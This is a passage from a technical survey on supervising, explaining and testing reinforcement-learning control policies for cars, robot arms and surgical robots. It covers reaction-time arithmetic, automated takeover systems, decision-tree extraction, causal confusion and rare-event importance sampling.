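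Driving more slowly gives the supervisor more time to react. At a speed of v m/s, the car travels 1.5v + v²/12 metres during a 1.5-second reaction and the stop that follows. This distance is 20 m at about 8.9 m/s (32 km/h), so a supervisor with that reaction time could begin to react at 20 m if the car went no faster. In field tests by Hu and colleagues, a small robot moved at about 0.4 m/s and would have covered 60 cm in 1.5 seconds. Success at that speed doesn't establish that a person could supervise a car in the same way.

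A written rule works better than human supervision in the last second before a collision. The shield described earlier checks the gap at every decision and prevents coasting when the gap is too small. This lets a person concentrate on problems that develop slowly or that no rule describes, such as a cyclist who looks about to turn.

### Attention and late takeovers

These calculations assume that the supervisor is paying attention, which becomes harder as the policy improves. The Pong policy eventually attempted a catastrophe once in 100,000 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a supervisor would watch for 22 hours between attempts. In the campus study, the vehicle could complete its route alone 20,000 decisions before training ended, so the driver had to stay ready for another half hour with little to do.

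Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give fatigue and inconsistent response times as reasons for replacing human supervisors, but did not measure either. The labelling mistakes in Road Runner are more direct evidence that small lapses matter, because 20 minutes of corrections prevented 95% of the deaths.

A late takeover can spoil the training data even if it prevents an accident. If a policy makes ten decisions a second, a supervising driver who reacts 1.5 seconds after its first mistake lets 15 bad decisions pass. Many methods treat decisions that the supervisor didn't interrupt as acceptable, so the policy may learn that all 15 were fine.

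An engineer can reduce this problem by moving the start of each takeover back by the supervisor's usual reaction time, much as Yee and colleagues shifted their delayed sensor readings. But reaction times vary, and too large an adjustment would label good decisions as bad. Shorter work shifts and lower speeds are simpler remedies. The supervisor could also rest if the system asked for help only near danger, but Saunders and colleagues point out that a system that decides when to ask must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. A resting supervisor may also need longer to understand the situation than one who was already watching.

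### Automating the takeover

Several systems published in 2026 automate the decision to take over, the correction, or both.

| System | When help starts | What takes over | What people still provide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoSERL (Liu and colleagues) | The robot strays from a recorded demonstration or gets stuck | Motion back to the demonstration, or a replay of part of it | One demonstration, two recovery points and a judgment of success |
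| UniIntervene++ (Lin and colleagues) | A learned scheduler expects help to pay off | A correction toward a demonstrated path, or a task-specific program | Demonstrations and an emergency override |
| SAGE (Hu and colleagues) | Predicted danger exceeds a threshold | A trained policy, a rule-based controller or a person | The expert, or the data and rewards for training it |
| Uncertainty-based advice (Abouelazm and colleagues) | The policy is unusually uncertain | A rule-based driver | The rules and a limit on the amount of advice |

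AutoSERL intervenes when a robot arm is more than 2 cm from the demonstration, unless the nearest point of the demonstration lies behind the arm. If the arm is near the object and makes no progress for 20 decisions, it returns to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In the main tests, all help stops once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the policies succeeded in all 50 trials on each of six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. On five of the tasks, training was at least as fast as with HIL-SERL, in which an operator makes corrections throughout training.

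The limit on help was necessary. When help continued throughout training on a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined because the policy came to depend on the help. Pang and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4o could intervene in every training episode. Abouelazm and colleagues also found that too much advice is harmful. In simulated intersections with fairly dense traffic, a policy trained without advice succeeded 67% of the time, while policies given advice for up to 25%, 50% and 75% of training succeeded 69%, 74% and 64% of the time. Advice lasting one decision at a time had almost no effect, probably because it was too brief to cover a whole manoeuvre. The best version gave advice for five decisions and then withheld it for at least five.

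A single demonstration can't cover every way of failing. When Lin and colleagues tested AutoSERL on five tasks, four of them new to it, it succeeded 74% of the time, and people still controlled the robot for 14% of the steps. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed without catching it. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the arm continued the task without the ring.

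UniIntervene++ handled this case because its task-specific program can reopen the gripper and try again. Its scheduler learns which source of control brings the most reward, after subtracting a penalty for using help. It periodically runs the policy without help to measure how good it has become. In tests on the five tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 269 of 300 attempts, compared with 251 for HIL-SERL. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, down from 54.03%.

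The policies still received help, including automated corrections, in 56% of the training steps on average. Lin and colleagues tested two tasks, moving the ring and folding a towel, without the task-specific program, and the policies never succeeded at either. Somebody had to prepare a program for each task to supply the knowledge that had previously come from the operator, and a surgeon's judgment about living tissue would be much harder to program.

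SAGE uses a signal that Hu and colleagues call "fear". Several networks predict what will happen over the next few steps, and the signal is

F = β · (predicted chance of a violation) + (1 − β) · (uncertainty)

If β is 0.5, the predicted chance is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.7, then F is 0.5. The threshold for a takeover falls when recent predictions have been inaccurate. The threshold might be 0.7 on a familiar road, so the policy keeps control, and 0.4 on an unfamiliar one, where F exceeds it and the expert takes over.

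Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on recorded traffic altered to be more dangerous. In 100 scenarios kept out of training, the policy trained with SAGE crashed in 13.2% of cases, compared with 43.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The expert was another trained policy, which can take over at once. A person with a 1.5-second reaction time would need the signal to rise while the braking car was still 30 m from the obstacle, 2.5 seconds before a collision. Hu and colleagues warn that the signal may be wrong when sensors fail or the situation is very unusual, which could delay a takeover. They don't claim that it guarantees safety.

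Abouelazm and colleagues compare the policy's uncertainty with its own recent values instead of using a fixed threshold. The comparison adapts as the policy learns, but it measures only relative danger. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, about a tenth of situations trigger a request for advice, whether every situation is safe or every situation is dangerous.

These systems therefore still need a backup, and automation can make a person worse at providing it. While the robot learned to move the ring with HIL-SERL, an operator controlled it for 39% of the steps, which kept the operator busy. With UniIntervene++, the operator controlled it for only 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds of a 131-minute training run, but still had to be ready to take over at any moment. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for help, but a car 20 m from an obstacle can't, so its backup has to be an automatic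 brake that works without the person.

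## Explaining the policy when human labels are few

When a supervisor takes over from a policy that is coasting toward a braking car 14 m ahead, the recording shows that coasting was wrong, but not why the policy coasted. If the policy misjudges distance, recording more short gaps should help. If it brakes only when it detects red brake lights, recording more stops behind braking cars will strengthen its reliance on the lights. The supervisor needs an explanation to decide what to record next.

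An operator deciding whether the policy may drive tonight, in the rain, needs an account of the whole policy that shows where it is unreliable. An investigator, like the supervisor, needs an explanation of a single action, such as the one the policy took before a crash, and may have weeks to find it.

### Readable policies and explanations added afterwards

Engineers can train a policy in a form that people can read, such as a list of rules or a *decision tree* (a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action), or they can train a neural network and explain it afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 54 that train a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque one, about half of them using decision trees.

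A readable policy is its own explanation, so the explanation has perfect fidelity. The policy still has to be small enough to follow, and even KoGuN's plainly worded rules can become harder to interpret once training has adjusted their weights. If an explanation is instead added after training, the engineer can keep whichever network performs best, but the explanation may describe that network incorrectly.

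In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) explain a trained policy in terms of task and risk. They train one network to predict future reward and another to predict the cost of future safety violations. They then group similar situations, map how the policy moves between the groups, and add both predictions to the map. In their user study, people understood policies about as well with this map as with an earlier one that lacked the predictions. They understood policies less well with explanations of single actions.

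The predictions were more useful to developers, who could use them to find weak points. Attacks guided by the explanation reduced one policy's safety by about 72%, and the researchers then protected it with a shield, without retraining. The error in the risk estimates was below 33.5%. If that is a share of the true risk, a 30% risk could appear as anything from 20% to 40%. That is accurate enough to find a weak point but not to decide when to brake. The risk network also needs examples of violations, so for a dangerous task it would have to be trained in a simulator.

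### Marking what matters in the picture

When experts have little time, each answer should help both to train the policy and to explain it. Language critiques try to do this by attaching a readable reason to each recorded action. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), a trainer watches recordings of the policy, labels actions as good or bad, and marks the objects that matter in the picture instead of giving reasons in words. Software finds and tracks the objects, so in a racing game the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones.

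Their method, EXPAND, makes several copies of each picture with everything outside the marks blurred, so one mark gives the network several examples of what to ignore. It applies the trainer's label to these copies too, and penalizes the network if blurring the background changes the value it gives to any action.

Guan and colleagues first used programs as trainers. In a small taxi game and in Pong, policies needed about 35% fewer labels with EXPAND than with methods that used only good-or-bad labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, the marks made no difference. People then trained policies to play the racing game, for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 labels with marks and 2,405 without, so marking reduced the number of labels by only 16%. The policies trained with marks did significantly better, although each method had only three runs.

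Two other ways of using the trainer's marks worked badly. A network trained to make its attention map resemble the marks failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Training another network to predict the marks and hiding the rest of the picture helped only in Pong. EXPAND's approach also lets engineers check the policy by blurring the background of a new picture, which should leave the policy's action unchanged.

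Marks can be too coarse for an emergency. A box around a stopped car includes its brake lights, so the policy could still respond to the lights instead of the distance. EXPAND also applies each mark to the frames from 2 to 0.2 seconds earlier, assuming the same objects mattered throughout. That assumption may fail in an emergency stop, which lasts about two seconds, because the important object may appear partway through.

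Eye trackers could collect similar information while the expert does the job. Guan and colleagues mention earlier imitation-learning work that used gaze, but it required sophisticated trackers and recordings collected in advance. Gaze is also ambiguous, because drivers check mirrors that turn out not to matter and may notice a hazard without looking straight at it.

### Finding the moments that mattered

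A judge who prefers one recording to another doesn't say which moments decided it. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, try to recover those moments from the same preferences that train the reward. As in T-REX, a network learns to give preferred trajectories a higher return. A second network gives each situation s a weight, and the return is

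G = Σ w(s) · score(s)

where w is the weight and the score measures how good the situation is. Training penalizes large weights, so most of them shrink toward zero. It also penalizes differences between neighbouring moments, because important events usually last for several decisions. What remains should be a few stretches that explain the preferences, such as the moments in a shooting game when an enemy is near.

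To test the weights, Zhang and Kashima removed the highest-weighted moments from expert demonstrations, 10% at a time up to 40%, and trained a policy on the rest by behavioral cloning. If the weights are right, this should harm the policy more than removing moments at random. The weights identified critical moments better than the size of the learned reward did, and learning them caused no significant loss of performance. The test needs expert demonstrations because removing an important mistake from a flawed demonstration could improve the policy.

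The analysis also showed that the learned reward located the start of events only imprecisely. The penalty for differences between neighbours may contribute to this. For the braking car, an error of two thirds of a second in timing the start of the danger would use up the whole safety margin. The weights explain the learned reward, but a policy trained on that reward may still respond to something else.

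A reward model can learn more from each human answer if it has an estimate of which moments matter. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, estimate importance using a network that predicts future situations, then steer more of the learned reward to the important moments. Policies learned faster and performed better in simulated walking and manipulation tasks. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more weight to moments that resemble expert demonstrations. This method could give a ladder emergency little weight if no expert has demonstrated one, even when the emergency was the reason for the judge's preference.

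An expert policy's behavior can provide important situations without further human labels. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, call them *strategic states* and find them as follows:

1. Calculate the most likely path between each pair of situations when the expert policy is in control.
2. Group situations that likely paths connect.
3. In each group, choose situations that many of the paths out of the group pass through, preferring ones that are far apart.

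In a game with four connected rooms, the groups matched the rooms and the strategic states were the doors. Luss and colleagues report that participants in a user study understood policies better with this method. But it favours states that the policy often visits, so it could miss an emergency that happens once in 1,000 approaches. SCRIM's scores are better suited to dangerous tasks because they measure how easily a small error leads to failure.

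### A calculation of importance

To find out which part of a situation the policy responded to, an engineer can change one input at a time. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, define the importance of an input as

|new action − old action| / δ

where δ is a small change in the input. They average the results for an increase and a decrease.

Suppose a policy always brakes just hard enough to stop at the obstacle, with deceleration v²/2d, where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the obstacle. At 12 m/s and 20 m away, it brakes at 3.60 m/s².

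| Change | New braking, m/s² | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to 21 m or 19 m | 3.43 or 3.79 | 0.18 per metre |
| Speed to 13 m/s or 11 m/s | 4.23 or 3.03 | 0.60 per m/s |
| Brake lights ahead switched off | 3.60 | 0 |

If a policy instead responded only to the brake lights, changing the distance or speed would have no effect, and switching the lights off would stop the braking. The calculation can therefore distinguish between two policies that match the same ten recordings.

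Speed scores more than three times as high as distance only because of the units. In km/h, its importance would be 0.17, slightly less than that of distance. Before ranking inputs, an engineer should scale each change to how much that input normally varies.

The calculation can also give a factor a misleading importance of zero. Suppose a policy either coasts or brakes fully, and starts braking at 13.2 m. Moving the obstacle from 20 m to 19 m doesn't change its action, so distance gets an importance of zero, although it determines when the car brakes. Wang and colleagues offer a second measure, the change in predicted return, which can detect such effects. But it can also exaggerate how much a factor matters to the policy's action. In their irrigation example, pests affect the expected harvest but not how much water the policy should give.

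Inputs can also affect each other. For example, humidity influences irrigation both directly and through crop growth. Wang and colleagues' method counts both effects, but someone has to supply a diagram of which inputs influence which.

### Do explanations help people teach?

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested explanations on people labelling data. In *active learning*, a model selects the cases it is least certain about for labelling, so that it learns more from a few labels. Their model used a person's census profile, including age, education and occupation, to predict whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year.

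Thirty-seven people recruited online completed the study, and the researchers excluded one who failed the attention checks. They randomly divided the other 36 into three groups of 12. One group saw only each profile, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw both, plus a bar chart of the five inputs that most influenced the prediction. After 20 practice cases, everyone labelled, in varying order, 20 cases for a new model trained on two examples and 20 for a model trained on about 200 more. In the table, satisfaction and workload are ratings from 1 to 5.

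| Model | What participants saw | Correct labels | Agreement with model | Satisfaction | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | Profile | 66.7% | 55.0% | 4.23 | 2.08 |
| New | Profile and prediction | 62.1% | 58.3% | 3.69 | 2.71 |
| New | Profile, prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 62.9% | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Trained | Profile | 54.2% | 47.9% | 4.18 | 2.25 |
| Trained | Profile and prediction | 58.8% | 55.8% | 3.63 | 2.67 |
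| Trained | Profile, prediction and explanation | 55.0% | 60.0% | 3.35 | 3.14 |

Explanations did not make the models learn better. The 20 labels raised the new model's accuracy by 12 to 14 points in every group but barely changed the trained model's accuracy. People also labelled less accurately for the trained model, because its remaining uncertain cases were harder.

Explanations helped people judge when a model was ready. Those who saw them rated their trust in using the new model at 2.42 out of 5 and the trained one at 2.99, a significantly larger rise than in the group that saw only profiles. In that group, people without AI experience trusted the models very highly, with little basis. Participants also rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones, so their ratings could serve as extra training data.

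The most worrying effect was *anchoring*, in which people's judgments move toward an answer they have already seen. Adding an explanation to the model's prediction helped people who had done well during practice to label more accurately, but those who had done badly became less accurate and accepted more of the model's wrong answers. That is a problem for dangerous tasks, where a shortage of experts tempts engineers to use less knowledgeable labellers.

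Explanations also added work, though the increase was statistically significant only for people with AI experience. They reduced satisfaction mainly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. Each group had 12 people and several results were close to the threshold for significance, so all these effects need confirmation in a larger study.

Participants wrote 258 comments about the explanations, and a little over half contained usable feedback. Most often, in 81 comments, they asked for the model to give some input more or less weight. In ten comments, they pointed out how inputs combine, for instance that working hours matter less in farming. A surgeon could correct a policy similarly by saying that it gives too little weight to the colour of the tissue.

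These results apply only partly to control tasks. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each case, but the braking car uses up its spare distance in two thirds of a second. A supervisor could therefore study explanations when reviewing takeovers, but not when deciding whether to take over. The census model was also simple enough for the chart to show exactly how much each input counted, whereas an explanation of a neural network may be wrong. Mistakes also matter more in control tasks because errors compound.

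Anchoring depends on how much a reviewer knows, so it could easily affect someone reviewing a robot's cuts. Ghai and colleagues suggest that people judge for themselves before they see the explanation, which would be easy to do with recorded operations.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree can replace a network or help explain it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an influential method for making such a tree. VIPER runs DAgger with a trained network as the expert and a decision tree as the learner, so it needs no further human labels. Unlike ordinary DAgger, it trains each new tree on a weighted sample of the collected situations, favouring those where the worst available action would greatly reduce the expected reward.

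This focuses the tree on dangerous moments. With the braking car's original rewards, the worst action at 20 m is one unnecessary moment of hard braking, which loses 1 point. At 12.5 m, coasting causes a collision and loses nearly 1,000 points more than braking. VIPER would therefore draw the second situation almost 1,000 times as often as the first.

A tree made with VIPER played Pong perfectly with 769 nodes, where each node is a question or a final action, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A person can trace one decision through a large tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through a deep tree to explain its actions. The tree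 for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

Software can check properties of a tree that are hard to check in a network. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs in Pong could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds for each of five situations. A leading tool for networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

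They also checked a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. It had played perfectly in tests, but the software found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. They fixed this by adding a question to the top of the tree, then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The proof relies on exact equations for the ball's motion and a minimum vertical speed. The trees received positions and speeds instead of pictures, so a similar proof for a surgical robot would not cover mistakes in locating the tissue.

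The original network did not have the fault near the edge, although it may have had others. A proof about the tree therefore applies only if the tree controls the machine. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the engineer also has to measure how closely the tree matches the network.

Rare emergencies barely affect how often the tree and the network choose the same action on average, just as they barely affect a policy's average success rate. Engineers should measure agreement separately for each hazard, in situations that the network itself reaches, and calculate how much each disagreement would reduce the return. Even perfect agreement proves only that the tree copies the network, including its mistakes.

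### Policies that respond to the wrong cue

A policy can match an expert's recorded actions for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine call this *causal confusion* in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, the policy may learn to brake only when the light is on.

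In a recorded stop of 20 braking decisions, the brake light is off at the first and on for the rest. A policy that brakes only when the light is on gets 19 of the 20 right. On the road, the same policy never starts braking, so the light never comes on and it gets all 20 wrong.

Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one policy received the car's recent path and another did not. The policy that received the path predicted held-out demonstrations better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, though both figures varied widely. A likely reason is that the recent path shows what the driver was just doing, which is usually what the driver does next.

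The problem persists in newer systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. It notes that the only fix shown to work across cases is the laborious one of repeatedly asking an expert. In the correction network it studies, copying an input is an exact solution to part of the training problem, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. Learned rewards have the same weakness. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, cites experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from large numbers of human preferences still relied on the wrong cues.

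Asking the expert a few well-chosen questions can help identify which inputs a policy should use. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can use any subset of the inputs. With distance, speed and the dashboard light, there are eight subsets. They then ask the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions. At 12.5 m with the light off, a policy using distance and speed brakes, whereas one using only the light coasts. The driver can say which is right without facing the danger. De Haan and colleagues report that their method needs far fewer questions than DAgger. The method can also compare the subsets by letting the policy drive with each one, but on a real road that would cause collisions.

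### Would an explanation reveal the wrong cue?

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced an action. If a policy follows the dashboard light, an accurate map should highlight the dashboard, and a reviewer would notice. If it follows the brake lights of the car ahead, the map highlights the back of that car, but a policy that judges distance by the car's size could produce much the same map.

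| Explanation, if accurate | Policy follows its own dashboard light | Policy follows the brake lights ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | Reveals it | May look the same as for distance |
| Decision tree | Reveals it if the light is one of the tree's inputs | Reveals it if lights and distance are separate inputs |
| Important moments | Show when the policy acted, but not the cue | Show when the policy acted, but not the cue |
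| Written reason | Reveals it if the reason mentions the light | "The car ahead is close" would hide it |
| Changing only the light | Reveals it | Reveals it |

The last row works because changing a cue is different from observing it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the difference for the dashboard light as

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1, but P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

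where "do" means that somebody switches the light on regardless of what the driver is doing. In recordings, the driver is nearly always braking when the light is on, but switching it on by hand doesn't make the driver brake. If it makes the policy brake, the policy has learned the wrong cue.

### Testing maps and written reasons

Wang and colleagues warn that many saliency methods measure how inputs and actions vary together, so they can highlight something that didn't cause the action. An engineer can test a saliency map by blurring the highlighted region, then blurring other regions of the same size. If the map is right, blurring the highlighted region should change the action much more. Guan and colleagues chose blurring because blacking out part of a picture can add a new meaning. In their taxi game, a black square marks the destination.

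This test can show that the policy uses the back of the car ahead, but not whether it uses the lights or the car's size. To find out, the engineer has to edit the picture so that the lights go off while the car stays where it is.

Some driving and robot models also give reasons in words, and engineers need to test these reasons separately. Suppose a model writes "the car ahead is close" and brakes. If an engineer edits the picture to turn off that car's brake lights and the model no longer brakes, the reason was wrong or incomplete, because the car is still as close. The engineer can also replace the sentence with "the road is clear" before the model chooses its action. If the model still brakes, its action probably doesn't depend on the sentence. If it doesn't brake, the sentence affects the action but may still misstate what the model detected.

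According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, robot models that take pictures and written instructions are largely insensitive to changes in the wording, and one proposed reason is that the detailed pictures overwhelm the short text. This finding concerns text that people give the model, but the reasons a model writes itself might also have little effect on its actions, so these tests are worth running.

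### What an explanation should pass before anyone relies on it

1. People who have studied the explanation should predict the policy's actions in new situations better than people who have only watched recordings. This follows a definition that Qing and colleagues cite, in which explainability is how consistently a person can predict the result. The situations should include every known hazard.
2. Changing the cue that the explanation identifies should change the action in the expected direction and by about the expected amount. Changing other cues should have little effect.
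3. Reviewers should be able to find a fault that the engineer planted. De Haan and colleagues created such faults by printing the previous action in a corner of a game's screen. An engineer could show reviewers ten pairs of explanations, each with one from a sound policy and one from a faulty one. Someone who guessed would identify at least nine of the faulty policies only about 1% of the time.
4. If the explanation is a simpler copy of the policy, the two should agree in each type of emergency as well as on average.
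5. Reviewers who see the explanation should not accept more wrong actions than reviewers who don't. The test should include people with the least knowledge who will use it, and should measure how long they take.

The tests for an investigator can take days, but an operator's explanation also has to be useful in the time available before the decision. The engineer has to repeat the tests after each retraining because the new policy may respond to different cues.

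## Testing the policy when failure is costly

An explanation can show that a policy responds to the wrong cue, but an engineer also needs to know how often the policy fails. The easiest test is to leave some expert recordings out of training and measure how closely the policy predicts the expert's actions in them. This is an *open-loop test*, because the recording determines each new situation regardless of what the policy does. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's own actions affect the situations it faces next.

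### Why predicting the expert is a weak test

Suppose the braking car is moving at 12 m/s, 13 m from the obstacle, and the driver brakes at a steady 5.6 m/s², which stops the car 14 cm short. One policy alternates between 5.2 and 6 m/s², so its average error is 0.4 m/s², and it stops about 10 cm short. Another always brakes at 5.3 m/s². Its average error is 0.3 m/s², so it would score better in an open-loop test, but it hits the obstacle at 2.5 m/s.

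Yee and colleagues measured both kinds of performance before their robot operated on live rabbits. They compared 31 policy designs. The designs differed in which network processed the camera images, how much of that network could change during training, how the policy learned the phase of the operation, whether the sensor timing was corrected, and how often the policy took a new observation. They tested each design in 16 attempts of 15 seconds each, using a simulator they had built from depth-camera recordings of a dead rabbit's organs.

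An attempt ended as a *violation* if the shaft of a simulated instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its trocar. This happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove an instrument into the floor of the simulated setup.

Yee and colleagues could not choose a design by violations alone, because a policy that does nothing never commits one. A large model previously trained on medical robots had violations in only 2 of 16 attempts, but it never closed the jaws on the tissue. The team therefore counted *full approaches*, in which the policy lifted the appendix by at least 10 mm, reached the place to cut and closed the jaws on tissue, all without a violation.

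The table shows five of the designs. All five use the same picture-processing network, a stack of blocks, and differ only in how many blocks training could change.

| Blocks that training could change | Error in predicting the surgeon | Violations in 16 attempts | Full approaches in 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 9 | 6 |
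| 4 | 0.142 | 11 | 5 |

The better a design predicted the surgeon's actions, the more often it committed violations. One possible reason is that a more flexible network fits the recorded pictures more closely but performs worse on the unfamiliar pictures that its own mistakes produce. An engineer who chose by prediction error would have picked the design in the last row, which committed violations most often.

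Prediction error also doesn't measure the effect of anything outside the network. The chosen design, with one trainable block, carried out three actions from each prediction before making a new observation. When it carried out only one, violations rose from 3 to 11, although the network and its prediction error hadn't changed.

The winning design's 13 full approaches in 16 attempts probably overstate its reliability. If all 31 designs had a true success rate of 60% and their results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one scored 13 or more. The winner therefore needs to be tested on attempts that weren't used to choose it. Yee and colleagues next ran their winning design on real robot arms with a dead rabbit.

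### How much a clean record proves

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

so after n clean trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean trials support only "below 1%". A policy that fails exactly 1% of the time would get through all 300 about one time in 20. If one trial fails, the engineer needs about 475 trials to support the same claim.

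When there are both successes and failures, the *Wilson interval* gives the range of true success rates that fit the results. For the chosen design's 13 full approaches in 16 attempts, the interval is 57% to 93%. For the three successes in four on the live rabbits, it is 30% to 95%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the policy will meet. Three hundred stops on one dry road are little better than one stop as a test of how the policy handles different roads. If an emergency occurs in one of every 1,000 approaches, 300 randomly chosen approaches have a 74% chance of including no emergency.

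Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion if they keep checking the results and stop testing when they like them. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compared two versions of a driving policy on a real car, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. On the main route, the reinforcement learning version got farther in all six pairs of drives. If the versions were equally good, that would happen one time in 64. But each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference, so researchers who check after every pair need a stricter statistical test. By that test, the average difference could still be anything from 50% of the route in favour of imitation to 57% in favour of reinforcement learning.

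The safety driver stopped all 12 drives after 30 to 57 m, so neither version was fit to drive the route. A comparison can show which of two policies is better even when both are unacceptable.

Showing through ordinary tests that a driving policy matches the human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. After any significant change to the policy, the testing would have to start over.

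### Making rare dangers common

An engineer can reduce the number of tests by making dangerous events more frequent than they are on the road, then correcting for it. The method is called *importance sampling*. Suppose a ladder falls in one of every 1,000 approaches, but the engineer makes it fall in half of 1,000 simulated ones. The policy crashes in 50 of the 500 approaches with a ladder and in none of the others. Each crash gets a weight equal to the event's natural probability divided by its probability in the test, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is

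50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 approaches. Ordinary testing would have produced one crash in 10,000 approaches on average, instead of 50 in 1,000.

Real traffic is harder because every vehicle makes a new choice several times a second. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for all those choices. If many ratios differ from 1, some weights become huge and others nearly zero, so the estimate depends on a few drives. Liu and Feng note that this noise can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which limited most earlier tests to short scenes with few vehicles.

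Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, kept most of the ratios at 1 by having the other vehicles in their simulator behave naturally nearly all the time. At critical moments, a trained network sets the probability that a selected vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The researchers trained this network only on those moments, which were less than 1% of the steps, and rewarded it for making the final estimate less noisy.

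In one experiment, a simulated car drove 400 m on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6 million drives in natural traffic and about once in 310 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the rates of rear-end, sideswipe and other crashes in the hostile traffic agreed with those in natural traffic, within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the hostile traffic.

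The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

More crashes don't always make a better test. When Feng and colleagues trained the hostile traffic on data from its own latest behavior, crashes became much more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the true crash rate.

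### When the simulator misses a hazard

The correction works only if every event that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. If the simulator contains no ladders, the estimated rate of ladder crashes is zero whatever the weights, and running more tests only makes the engineer more confident in the wrong number. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but mention weather only as a possible extension, so their crash rates don't cover ice.

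The natural probabilities must also be right. If ladders actually fall in one of every 100 approaches, the estimate in the example is ten times too low. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticizes rare-event tests because they often rely on simplified traffic models, which can make the simulated behavior unrealistic. Its method searches the vehicles' full paths for dangerous behavior and penalizes paths that depart too far from normal driving. This should make the hazards more believable, but the method can't produce hazards that the traffic model can't represent.

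Simulated road users can also hide a policy's mistakes. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, warn that a policy that accelerates when it should yield may still avoid a collision because the simulated drivers always make room. Such a policy would pass a test that counts only collisions.

### When several actions are acceptable

Counting collisions also doesn't distinguish a sensible swerve from a reckless one that happens to miss. Measuring the distance from the recorded driver's path doesn't either, so Waymo's dataset of unusual driving situations includes expert ratings.

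The raters first find the earliest moment when the danger is visible. A model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, and software reduces them to about a dozen. The raters choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate. Each chosen trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a trajectory has several faults.

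The *Rater Feedback Score* compares a new plan with these three trajectories after 3 and 5 seconds. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, a plan gets a trajectory's full score if it is within 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways at 3 seconds, and within 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. At lower speeds the allowances shrink, to half at a crawl. Outside them, the score is

(rater's score) × 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the error divided by the allowance, using whichever direction is worse. A plan that is 5 m too far forward at 3 seconds has e = 1.25, so a trajectory rated 10 gives it 5.6 points for that moment. The plan gets the best score that any of the three trajectories gives it, averaged over the two times, but never less than 4.

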